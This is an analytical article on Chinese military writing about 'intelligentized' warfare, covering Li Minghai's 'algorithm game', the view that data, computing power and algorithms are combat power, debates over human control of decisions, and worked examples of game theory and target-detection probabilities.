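# Algorithmic superiority and machine-speed decision-making in Chinese military writing on intelligentized war

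## What intelligentized warfare is and who writes about it

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the term China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, uses for war in which sensing, command, weapons and support all depend on artificial intelligence. PLA officers and researchers have written extensively about it since the late 2010s, and many of them expect the side with better algorithms and faster decisions to win. Foreign analysts read these articles closely because they have little else to go on. The Chinese military has been opaque about its AI strategy, as a writer in the American security magazine War on the Rocks observed.

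### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages according to the technology that decides the outcome. In the 2013 edition of its textbook *The Science of Military Strategy*, the Academy of Military Sciences (the PLA's main research institute) named materials, energy and information as the three ingredients of war. Mechanized warfare relied on materials and energy, and armies won by destroying people and equipment. In informatized warfare, networks and information decide the outcome, so a cyberattack on the enemy's chain of command can matter as much as a bombardment. Intelligentized warfare is the next stage. Iida traced this sequence through Chinese sources in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, written for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the defence ministry's research institute.

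Official wording changed more slowly than the theorists' writing. The Central Military Commission issues "strategic guidelines", which tell the PLA what kind of war to prepare for. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American think tank RAND, traces them from "Local Wars Under Modern, High-Tech Conditions" in 1993 to "Informatized Local Wars" in 2015. In 2019 the government's defence white paper added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", a change Yatsuzuka noted that year in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*. But Wuthnow's table of the guidelines, in teaching slides for the US National Defense University, still lists informatized local wars for 2019.

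Chinese authors disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made older armies obsolete. Li Minghai, of the same university, argues from economics that people fight the way they produce, so war must change once machines do the calculating that brains used to do. In 2019 he named the resulting form of confrontation the "algorithm game". Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College disagree, and call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida traces the disagreement to different forecasts about the technology. Authors who expect AI to overtake human intelligence fairly soon see a break with the past, while those who expect a useful assistant see a continuation.

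The first wave of Western studies appeared before the PLA had officially settled what intelligentization meant. Ben Noon and Chris Bassler, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, wrote that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition, let alone a formal plan. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), from the American research organisation CNA, described a continuing debate and a PLA still exploring how it would fight with AI. There was less doubt about the belief in a shift to intelligentized warfare, which Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, attributed to Chinese military leaders generally.

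### Systems confrontation

The interest in algorithms builds on an older idea, systems confrontation (*tixi duikang*), the PLA view that modern war is fought between whole networks of forces and that contests between single units or weapons matter much less. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), another RAND study, traces this view to Chinese observation of the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. Yugoslavia lost the Kosovo War with its army relatively intact because the system that should have directed and supplied that army had stopped working.

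For each campaign, the PLA plans to assemble an "operational system" with five parts: command, firepower strike, information confrontation (cyber and electronic warfare), reconnaissance intelligence, and support. Networks connect the parts, and PLA authors claim that the connected system outperforms the sum of its parts. But if one part fails badly, the system can become less effective than the sum of its remaining parts, so a small number of well-chosen strikes might defeat a large force. The US Army's training command, TRADOC (2025), still describes the Chinese approach in these terms, with the same five parts as targets.

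Engstrom found four kinds of target in the PLA literature on "system destruction warfare", the method of attack that goes with this view:

- the flow of information through the enemy's system;
- its essential functions, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower;
- the physical nodes and networks that carry out those functions;
- its timing and tempo.

Decision speed matters in attacks on tempo. Such attacks aim to disrupt the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation, so that its forces act too late or out of order even if their weapons are undamaged.

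### Decision cycles, kill chains and the human role

The usual model of decision speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a repeated sequence of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Soldiers call it the OODA loop, or the decision cycle. When a warship is under attack, for example, its radar picks up a fast contact (observe), the crew works out that the contact is a missile and not an airliner (orient), the captain chooses to fire (decide), and the ship launches an interceptor (act). The result changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In Boyd's account, the side that completes the loop faster acts on current information, while its opponent reacts to a situation that has already changed.

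PLA authors apply the model directly to AI. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot absorb the volume of changing battlefield information, so decisions that rely on a commander alone come too late to be useful. He titled one article "Future Wars Will Be Fought to Capture the Dominance of Intelligence". The established term for this dominance is command of intelligence (*zhizhiquan*), which covers both machine and human intelligence and is analogous to command of the air or sea. The narrower term algorithmic superiority (*suanfa youshi*) means having algorithms that turn data into sound decisions better and faster than the opponent's do.

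A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It overlaps with the decision cycle but concerns how a particular target is handled, often by several units. For example, a satellite finds a ship, a drone tracks it, a headquarters assigns a missile battery to strike it, and another sensor checks for a hit. Disrupting any step before the strike can save the target.

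The speed of either process depends partly on what people still have to do. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action, as when the warship's captain authorises every shot. With a human *on* the loop, the system fires by itself while the captain watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Each step away from individual approval saves time but removes a chance to catch a mistake.

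In 2019, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences proposed dividing command authority between people and machines by level of command. Machines would command tactical actions such as air, missile and network defence, where human reactions are too slow, but people should keep direct command when an action is politically sensitive or the setting is complex. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate resources, machines would receive part of the authority. People would always decide when to start and end fighting and whether to use weapons that can kill on a large scale, however good the technology became. Iida, who reports the proposal, found no consensus on it among Chinese authors, who did not even share a term for joint decisions by people and machines.

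The last terms describe how wars begin and grow. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It fails when each side believes that the first strike would be decisive, because each then has a reason to hurry and knows that the other does too. A system that a few fast strikes could paralyse gives both sides such a reason. Strategic stability is broader and means that nuclear-armed states have no strong incentive to start a nuclear war or race for advantage. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's actions make a conflict grow without that side expecting or intending it. PLA authors connect this danger with machine speed. The PLA's contrasting idea of war control is that a state can deliberately manage a conflict's start, scale, pace and end. Burke and colleagues found that, in PLA thinking, such control depends on information dominance.

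### The authors and the standing of their articles

Most people who write about intelligentized warfare work in the PLA's schools and research institutes. The National Defense University trains senior officers, the Academy of Military Sciences does research for the high command, and the National University of Defense Technology is the PLA's university for science and engineering. Others teach at service colleges such as the Naval University of Engineering and the Army Academy of Armored Forces. Engineers at state arms companies, which have products to sell, also contribute. Li Fenglei, who predicted that unmanned systems would become the "main force" of intelligentized war, worked for the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a missile maker. Much of the writing appears in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, on its Military Forum page. Longer pieces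 appear in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences.

A signed article in either place is not doctrine. Burke and colleagues describe a hierarchy with the party leader's military theory at the top, then the strategic guidelines, then the operational concepts and doctrine that follow from them. Officers' essays discuss all of these but are not part of the hierarchy. Even the textbooks are not doctrine in the strict sense, as Joel Wuthnow noted in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, although their authors probably saw classified material, including the guidelines.

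An article in an official publication shows that its author holds a view and that the editors thought it fit for officers to read. A view that appears over several years and from several institutions can fairly be called widespread. Articles are less reliable evidence of plans and equipment. Engstrom found PLA authors treating early-warning satellites as a component of the PLA's operational system when China did not yet have them. He also cautioned that the absence of an advance from published writing proves little, since the PLA may not publish its more important ones. There may also be a bias in who writes. The Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, whom Iida cites, saw eager theorists on one side of the Chinese debate and more cautious practitioners on the other.

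### What *PLA Daily* printed in 2023

The most systematic count of this literature comes from *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force. Takagi reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132, just over a third, dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI. He chose 2023 because it followed the October 2022 party congress, at which Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times.

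| Area | Articles | What the authors expect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Faster decisions, forecasts of how a plan will fare, draft plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Surprise attacks, long missions in deep water or at high altitude, swarms |
| Cognitive domain operations (influence on how people think and decide) | 14 | Deepfakes and messages that fit the individual target |
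| Situational awareness | 10 | Useful information out of more sensor and internet data than people can read |

The largest group, on decision-making, includes a three-phase forecast. In the first phase, a commander consults a large language model about past wars that resemble the current one. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI is used throughout the process from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. AI's exam scores, including a result above 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, are taken as evidence that it could surpass most commanders and that the third phase will come.

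Other authors in the same newspaper objected that battlefield data are unlike an examination, which has a known answer and a text not written to deceive. The data are unlabelled, incomplete and full of the enemy's deceptions, so a learning system can pick up false patterns from them. Some added that a model would need quantum computers to relearn within minutes or seconds, as the pace of battle would require.

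In the articles Takagi studied, authors warned that unmanned weapons could escape control or kill civilians indiscriminately, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that an adversary could deliberately poison the data. They also warned of unintended first strikes and of military operations too fast for political leaders to follow. Some wanted a human in the loop for legal and ethical reasons, and some held that people would remain the decisive factor in war for the foreseeable future. Takagi attributes the continued pursuit of AI despite these risks to a maxim that recurs in the articles, that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. In the Chinese debate, AI is compared to the motor car, which ended London's problem with horse manure. If AI similarly brings a form of war with new rules, its current defects may matter less.

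Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers, which is somewhat more than his method can support. A newspaper can print one officer's warning and another's enthusiasm without the PLA as an institution having weighed the two. His sample also covers only 2023, so it can't show whether interest was rising or falling. That year was unusual because it was the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, which the articles mention repeatedly. Officers also had strong reason to write about a term their commander-in-chief had just endorsed. Finally, the sample excludes journals, where an author has room to show how a claim would work.

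Iida's study for NIDS provides a partial check on Takagi's findings, using earlier articles. It appeared in Japanese as 飯田 (2020), *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, and in English, with some updates, in January 2022. Iida read articles mostly from 2018 to early 2020 and did not count them. He found the same hopes for unmanned forces at the front, joint human-machine decisions and influence over the enemy's mind. He also found many of the same worries, including that AI might misjudge unexpected events or accept planted misinformation. No author he read expected AI to matter little. The main addition in Takagi's material is large language models. This agreement suggests that the themes were stable well before ChatGPT, although both scholars relied heavily on the same newspaper. Iida also looked for signs of preparation, such as new units or deployed equipment designed for intelligentized war, and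 found none.

### The official position in 2026

By 2026 intelligentization was firmly part of China's official plans. At the March session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, the authorities announced a three-stage path of modernization that develops mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, according to *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026), from the Russian arms-trade research centre ЦАМТО. The official plan thus adds intelligentization to the older stages rather than replacing them, a position closer to that of the "continuation" camp among the theorists.

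Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, when he presided over a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. He called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to *Xi Focus* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua. In Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), the last phrase is *zhinenghua junshi tixi*, literally an "intelligentized military system". *Tixi*, which means a system of systems, is also the word used in "systems confrontation".

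Xi's statement carries far more authority than any signed article but is far less specific. He mentioned unmanned technology and networks, but in Xinhua's two accounts he did not mention algorithms, decision speed or which decisions a machine may make. He set deadlines of 2027 for the PLA's centenary goals and 2030, the end of the five-year plan, for "decisive progress" towards basic modernization, but gave no date for the intelligentized system itself.

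## Li Minghai's "algorithm game" of 2019

In early 2019, seven years before Xi's Politburo speech, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote that systems confrontation was turning into an "algorithm game" (*suanfa boyi*), in which superiority in algorithms would bring superiority in war. Analysts in Washington and Taipei were discussing the phrase within months, partly because Li seemed to offer a way to eliminate the uncertainty of battle.

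### The two articles and their dates

Li introduced the phrase "algorithm game" in a *PLA Daily* article, "Where Are the Changes to Winning Mechanisms in Intelligentized Warfare?" A "winning mechanism" is the PLA's term for what causes one side to win. A companion piece, "Winning Mechanisms in Intelligentized Warfare", followed in the second 2019 issue of the magazine *Front Line*. Howard Wang and John Dotson identified both in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019), published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief. They date the first article to 15 January and the second to 22 February, the day the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences republished the second online.

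Li's *PLA Daily* article probably appeared on 15 January, although Bill Gertz dated it to 19 January when he reported Li's argument in The Washington Times (2019) on 30 January. Xinhua's online copy has the earlier date in its web address, and the sentences Gertz quotes on algorithmic superiority match those that Wang and Dotson take from the 15 January text.

Gertz also treated the article as an outline of how the PLA plans to use AI, which overstates its standing. Wang and Dotson knew of no official doctrinal publication that had adopted Li's ideas. Li was a senior colonel and a prominent academic. In Wang and Dotson's English text he directs the university's National Security Studies Institute, but in a Taiwanese translation of that text, *算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響* (2019), he is deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response.

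### From unread data to victory

The passages that these analysts quote add up to the following argument:

1. Fog settles on the battlefield because a force cannot process its data in time.
2. Good algorithms turn large amounts of data into usable intelligence fast enough to clear the fog.
3. A force that sees clearly can forecast how the battle will develop and choose the best way to fight.
4. That force gets its warnings earlier and decides sooner, so it can deploy and attack before its opponent is ready.
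5. Superiority in algorithms therefore produces superiority in war.

The side with the better algorithm thus reads the data sooner and picks the better plan. Li expected quantum computing to add to both advantages. Eastwood (2019) reports in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, an earlier China Brief article, that Li thought quantum computers could keep producing new plans as the enemy's situation changed, and so keep disrupting the enemy's intentions and deployments. Gertz reports that Li expected an exponential speed-up. But computer scientists know of exponential quantum speed-ups only for particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, and nobody has shown that planning a battle is one of them.

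Wang and Dotson translate Li's conclusion as a promise of "winning without fighting", while Gertz quotes it as "prevailing before battle starts". The Taiwanese translation, which appears to restore Li's own words, has *wei zhan er xian sheng*, literally "not yet fought, and already won". Gertz's version is closer. Li claims that the better algorithm settles the outcome in advance, though the battle may still take place. This reading also fits his expectation of pre-emptive attacks, which a force that won without fighting would not need to launch.

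Li's forecasts would work as he describes only if nearly all of the fog of war came from a backlog of data. Eastwood, following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, uses "fog of war" for all the uncertainty and confusion of a battlefield. Li's sentence, in Gertz's translation, refers to fog that arises from a data backlog, which faster processing clears by definition. Faster processing doesn't reveal a submarine that no sensor has detected, or the intentions of a commander who hasn't made a decision. If the enemy has planted some of the data, it may only produce a mistake sooner. Some of the 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 that CNA surveyed warned about corrupted data.

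### Why algorithms should outrank information and firepower

Li's general case for intelligentized war does not establish that algorithms matter more than anything else. Hsieh Yu-lin's article in a Taiwanese air force journal, *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020), lists the causes Li gave in *Front Line*: changes in the economy, competition between great powers, and recent wars that served as a testing ground. These are good reasons to expect armies to adopt AI, but an army could adopt it for all of these reasons and still find that missiles mattered more than algorithms.

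Li's remarks about data suggest a better reason. When information was scarce, the side with more sensors and better networks had the advantage. Once both sides collect more than their staffs can read, another sensor only adds to the unread data, and the side that processes it faster has the advantage. Firepower is similar, since a missile is useful only if a headquarters picks the right target while it is still there. Hsieh cites a July 2019 article by Zhang Shen for the resulting sequence, in which the side with better algorithms finds, decides, strikes and destroys first, at every level from strategy to the single weapon.

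This reasoning holds only while a force has plenty of data and weapons ready to act on them. If the enemy hides, jams or stops transmitting, data become scarce, and a good sensor may matter more than a good algorithm. Better targeting also helps little once a force has run out of missiles.

PLA authors also disagreed about how much of the advantage would be speed. Hsieh compiled a comparison from two other Chinese newspaper articles of 2019, in which the big eat the small in mechanized war, the fast eat the slow in informatized war, and the clever control the foolish in intelligentized war. In this scheme, the advantage shifts from speed in informatized war to the quality of decisions in intelligentized war. Li wanted both speed and good decisions from the same algorithm, but the two can conflict because a longer search usually finds a better plan.

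### Machines that fight and a staff that calculates

In *Front Line*, Li wrote that the key factor in operations was changing from information to *jiqi zhuzhan*. The phrase is closer to "machines as the main combatants" than to Wang and Dotson's translation, "machines leading in battle", which sounds like machines in command. Hsieh uses *zhuzhan* for the principal weapons of each period, from swords to tanks and missiles. Li was writing mainly about who does the fighting, and he expected unmanned systems to do much of it. Eastwood adds that he also expected them to shorten the decision cycle.

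Li's main example came from Syria. According to Gertz's summary of his article, Russian forces attacked an Islamic State position there in late 2015 with ten unmanned ground vehicles and a drone, killing 70 fighters. Li called this the first operation by a mainly robotic force. Even if the account is accurate, it is weak evidence for an algorithm game, because the defenders had no comparable machines and the summary does not indicate how much algorithms, rather than remote operators, controlled the vehicles. Hsieh notes that a later Russian robot in Syria, the Uran-9, lost contact with its operators and fired late. Li's other examples are even more speculative, including a beetle-sized drone that recognises a soldier's face and strikes his head.

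The "digital staff" (*shuzi canmou*) comes from the January article and concerns command. Li predicted that decisions would move from the human brain to what Wang and Dotson translate as "AI decisions". A *canmou* is a staff officer, who gathers information, drafts plans and advises the commander, who decides. The tasks Li gives to algorithms fit that job: forecasting the battle, comparing ways to fight it and redrafting the plan when the enemy moves. But he also described a "cloud brain" that would link combat units to an intelligent network and connect battlefield decisions to the control of weapons. Eastwood notes that Li gave no concrete steps for building it, and thinks such capabilities may be decades away.

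It is unclear how much a human commander would still do. Li's Chinese term for the new kind of decision, *zhineng juece*, literally means "intelligent decision-making", which people working with machines could also do. This reading would put Li close to his colleagues. Iida found that PLA writers generally expected officers and AI to decide together, and most of the writers in CNA's survey kept people in command, especially at the strategic level. A minority expected machines to replace them completely. Li's explicit contrast with decisions by the human brain suggests that he was closer to the minority, but his use of the word for a staff officer suggests the opposite. Wang and Dotson conclude only that he expected some parts of decision-making to become automatic, and his words don't support much more than that.

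### What Li borrowed from game theory

The term *suanfa boyi* predates Li's use of it. Wang and Dotson point out that the words form the core of the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory, an academic field that combines computer science with the study of strategic choice. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. Among other things, the field studies how to compute equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. The field had security uses before Li wrote. In 2017 An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, discussed applying it to border patrols and the protection of infrastructure.

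A small patrol problem shows how the theory works. Suppose a guard has one patrol for two sites. An attacker gains 3 by hitting site A unguarded, 1 by hitting site B unguarded, and nothing by hitting a guarded site, and the guard loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always protects A, the attacker hits B and gains 1. If the guard protects A at random with probability *p*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) from A and *p* from B. When *p* is 3/4, the attacker expects only 3/4 from either site. The attacker can guarantee an expected gain of 3/4, whatever the guard does, by choosing at random and hitting A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise.

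In the passages that Wang and Dotson, Eastwood and Gertz quote, Li names no players, payoffs or equilibrium. He describes a force that forecasts its enemy's moves and disrupts the enemy's plans, but he doesn't ask how an enemy who expected this would respond, which is the question game theory starts with. He borrows only game theory's name and the image of two calculating opponents. The name is less technical than it looks, because *boyi* is also an ordinary word for rivalry, and Hsieh uses it for military competition between states.

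The idea also had sources closer to the military. In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, introduced the term "algorithmic warfare", and the Pentagon set up a team with that phrase in its name. Hsieh cites Chinese articles from 2017 and 2018 about the American effort, so officers had a model for the vocabulary before Li wrote, although Hsieh does not trace Li's phrase to it.

Eastwood found a closer predecessor in Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, two PLA researchers who wrote in 2018 about "cognitive confrontation". They wrote that each side tries to understand the battlefield faster and better than the other while damaging the other's understanding, and that this contest replaces the struggle for control of land, sea and air. Eastwood thinks Li built on their idea and made algorithms the means of winning that contest. Similar language was common by then. A Xinhua article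 of March 2018 had explained intelligentized operations through six slogans, including command of intelligence, connection through the cloud and the fusion of brains with machines.

### Whether better algorithms could win an unequal war

If two navies have similar ships, satellites and missiles, the better algorithm might well decide a battle between them. If one has half as many missiles as the other, or fights much farther from its bases, its algorithms also have to make up for that disadvantage.

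The patrol problem gives some idea of how far they could. Against an attacker who randomises correctly, no algorithm can bring the guard's expected loss below 3/4, however fast it runs. A second patrol brings the loss to zero. Better calculation helps when the opponent plays badly. If an attacker always goes for A, the richer site, a guard who notices this can stop him every time. So resources and geography set the result a side can guarantee, and algorithms determine how close it comes to that result and how well it exploits an opponent's mistakes. War is far more complicated than this, and mistakes are common, so the gains from exploiting them could be large, but a side would still need the resources to do so.

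Li can be read as saying that the better algorithms decide the outcome between forces whose sensors, networks and weapons are already comparable, which would answer this objection. Wang and Dotson note that he presented the algorithm game as a feature of conflict between first-tier forces. His definition of intelligentized war, which Hsieh takes from *Front Line*, includes networks and intelligentized weapons as well as AI. Hsieh also cites an October 2019 article by Li on the need for weapons to counter an enemy's unmanned systems, which suggests that he did not think algorithms alone decide wars. On this reading, systems confrontation continues during the algorithm game, because each side's algorithms need a working system to run on.

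Some of Li's claims are too sweeping for that reading. He wrote that large groups of robots might exceed the power of a nuclear explosion, and Gertz reports a prediction that AI-driven aircraft would quickly defeat all advanced fighters. Some authors in CNA's survey also thought that AI could help a weaker country offset a stronger one's advantages, but they were counting on cheap robots, a material advantage, as well as clever software. CNA also found Chinese writers who pointed out that AI systems need electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack. A side with inferior algorithms and enough missiles could therefore try to remove the other side's advantage by force.

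Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars in Beijing, rejected altogether the idea that war is moving from a contest of systems to a contest of algorithms. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), they described current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They expected it to make individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, to allow looser networks that are harder to destroy, and to speed up the decision cycle. Because all of these changes make the existing informatized system more effective, they predicted informatized war with intelligent units in it. Their account explains the same effects as Li's without requiring algorithms to matter more than everything else, and it seems the safer description of forces that differ in equipment.

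Li's claim is also hard to test. An air force can count aircraft and observe who controls the sky, but the quoted passages offer no way to measure algorithmic superiority before the fighting starts. If the better algorithm is defined as the one that produced the winning decisions, Li's conclusion is true by definition and doesn't help planners. To be useful, the claim would need a separate measure, such as forecast accuracy in exercises against an opponent who uses deception.

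The broader idea spread after 2019. Some of the writers CNA surveyed expected war to become a contest between competing algorithms. According to Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, from Li's university, made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. That endorsed the general theory, but not necessarily the algorithm game. Wang and Dotson were interested in whether better forecasts could help the PLA regulate the intensity of a war. Chang Chih-wei's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, also uses the phrase, and places algorithm games at the core of the PLA's new approach to wargaming. The phrase suits wargaming better than it suits Li's battlefield, because a wargame has defined players, permitted moves and a way of deciding who won.

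## The 2020 argument that data, algorithms and computing power are combat power

Li Minghai's account of the "algorithm game" did not specify what an algorithm needs in order to win. A year later, on 11 February 2020, *PLA Daily* published one answer, *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building the Chain of Advantage for Future Operations"). In it, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020) argued that the PLA should build up advantages in data, computing power and algorithms and use them to drive the decision cycle, which they presented as a new way to generate combat power. Like Li Minghai's, it is a signed article, but it is more practical because it breaks machine intelligence down into things an army can collect, buy or run short of.

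### "Data in the loop"

Li and Zhao describe informatized warfare as war with "people in the loop", where results depend mainly on how capable the people are and how much their information systems can process. In intelligentized warfare, they write, there is "data in the loop", and both sides compete first for control of data. The phrase refers to who handles the information, rather than to the usual distinction between a human in, on or out of the loop. Li and Zhao want machines to do most of the data cleaning, searching and pattern recognition, with people assisting. They describe the planning software as an aid to decision, so the commander still decides. In an article on the same newspaper page, Zhao Guolin and two co-authors credit AI with multiplying the benefits of a human in the loop.

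Li and Zhao's chain has four links:

1. **Data.** Satellites, drones, ocean monitoring, underwater sensors and electronic reconnaissance feed a common store, in which all records share one system of time and position.
2. **Computing power.** Supercomputers and cloud storage connect records from different sources, and machine learning uses them to recognise targets and forecast what happens next.
3. **Algorithms.** Software looks for relationships that a person would not find by logical reasoning, trains on simulated battles and proposes plans.
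4. **Weapon control.** Data centres and supercomputing centres load routes and strike plans into weapons, either beforehand or in real time.

The last link justifies calling data, algorithms and computing power "combat power". Li and Zhao write that the advantage must finally show in the weapons that carry out the operation, so even an excellent model would add little combat power if it had no weapons to direct.

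Chinese authors rank the elements differently. Li and Zhao place algorithms at the core of the chain. But *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's defence ministry think tank, reports another view from a 2021 article by Wu Mingxi. In that view, computing power is the core and will affect a war more than firepower, mobility and information power combined.

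### What each element does

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one to recognise ships, engineers give it images with the correct answers, called labels, attached. They measure how far its outputs are from the labels and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this until the model also does well on images it has not seen. Labelling often takes the most work, because an analyst may have to mark each ship by hand. Military exercises are a good source of labels because the umpires know afterwards where every ship was.

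Computing power limits how large a model engineers can train and how quickly they can train it. For a language model, the number of calculations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data, so doubling both quadruples the work. Sun Bolin, a major general and researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, writes in *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (Sun, 2026) that GPT-3, an early example, had about 175 billion parameters and drew on 45 terabytes of data. Sun adds that video models need at least a thousand times the training data and running power of text models. This matters to an army because its sensors produce far more images and signals than text. Computing power also determines how quickly a model responds once it is in service.

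The algorithm is the method by which the model learns, combines different kinds of evidence, and turns a picture of the situation into a recommendation. Sun cites an American experiment in which a machine-learning model made 27,300 forecasts of ammunition demand and was right 74 percent of the time, against 25 percent for the existing system. A better method can evidently get much more out of supply records, but nobody supplying those records was trying to mislead the model, as an enemy would.

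### Finding one destroyer

Suppose there are 200 ships in a stretch of sea and one is an enemy destroyer. Suppose also that a model reading satellite images recognises the destroyer 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other ships. The model would produce about four false alarms for every correct detection, so a flagged ship would have only a 19 percent chance of being the destroyer, even though these invented error rates are low.

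Radio data can make up much of the difference. Radars and radios of the same type emit slightly different signals. Zhao Guolin and his co-authors propose combining these "fingerprints" with a database of each target's usual tracks, speeds and operating hours. If the radio test recognises the destroyer 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches 1 percent of other ships, and the two tests' errors are independent, a ship that passes both has about a 96 percent chance of being the destroyer. Li and Zhao expect this gain from connecting isolated data.

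A shortage of any one element can undo it:

- **Too little data.** If the training set has few labelled images of this class of destroyer, the image test might recognise it only 60 percent of the time and wrongly flag 10 percent of other ships. The chance that a ship passing both tests is the destroyer then falls to 73 percent, and the system misses the destroyer nearly half the time. Faster computers would deliver the same poor answers sooner.
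- **Too little computing power.** A destroyer at 30 knots can be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its last position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is more than 2,800 square nautical miles, 36 times as large. A correct answer that takes an hour may be useless to a missile crew.
- **A poor algorithm.** A distant receiver often gives only the direction of a signal, and several ships may lie along it. Software that picks the wrong one attaches a perfect radar match to a tanker.

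Even when all three are adequate, the destroyer's captain can switch off the radar and radios, which leaves only the satellite image and its 19 percent. To counter this, Zhao Guolin and his co-authors suggest recording the ordinary radio, television and satellite signals in an area during peacetime, so that software can later spot the disturbances caused by a silent ship or aircraft. That again depends on data collected long before the fight. The captain could also send out a decoy that imitates both the ship's shape and its signals. Both tests would then fail together, and the 96 percent figure would be wrong.

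After identifying targets, the algorithm has to choose among them and among weapons. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that in August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes. Li and Zhao want the process to continue during the missile's flight, with the weapon comparing images in several wavelengths with stored features of a moving target and correcting its aim as it approaches.

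Chinese institutions are working on combining intelligence from different sources. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, found a December 2024 patent application from a state-owned defence research institute for a military language model trained on satellite imagery, intercepted signals, human sources and open publications. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", a system from the People's Armed Police Engineering University that combines a language model with analysis of several kinds of data to help plan tasks. Neither report shows how well such a system would perform against an enemy that is hiding.

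### Command of intelligence

Li and Zhao call command of intelligence the "key support" for winning an intelligentized war but do not define it. The term most naturally means leading in data, computing power and algorithms together, but they present it as something the chain depends on, not as its end result.

Other authors gave it a larger role. In PLA Daily in April 2020, Qi Jianguo argued that command of the sea, air and land had dominated mechanized warfare, while command of information, cognition and intelligence would dominate informatized warfare. He wrote that whoever holds command of intelligence can control the battlefield. Qi treated intelligent technology as a feature of informatized war, so he did not need to propose a new stage of warfare.

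The comparison with command of the air is weaker than it looks because data and algorithms do not exclude an opponent in the same way. An air force that commands the air can fly while its opponent largely can't, and both sides can see this. But two navies can photograph the same sea on the same morning and both run good models on the pictures. Li and Zhao come closest to describing exclusion when they write that an efficient decision cycle will trap the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting. They assert this in a single clause and do not explain how one side's faster processing would cause it.

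On the same page as Qi's article, Ni Zhixiang and Li Zhihua wrote that no technology, however advanced, will make war completely transparent. Even a side with a clear lead would therefore decide with incomplete information.

### Zhu Xiaoqian's version in 2026

By 2026 the argument had a more senior author, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, which specialises in communications and the command of ground forces. He wrote in *China Military Science* that the PLA must gather and analyse huge amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce the best plans, he argued, and AI should automate decisions as events unfold. Bloomberg reported on the article in August 2026, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried the report in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх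 війнах* (2026).

Zhu's sequence of data, analysis, algorithm and decision is close to Li and Zhao's, but he wants a different result from it. For Li and Zhao the advantage has to end in a weapon, while Zhu expects cognitive warfare to replace the physical domain as the basis of advanced combat capability. He wants AI to keep the PLA ahead in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

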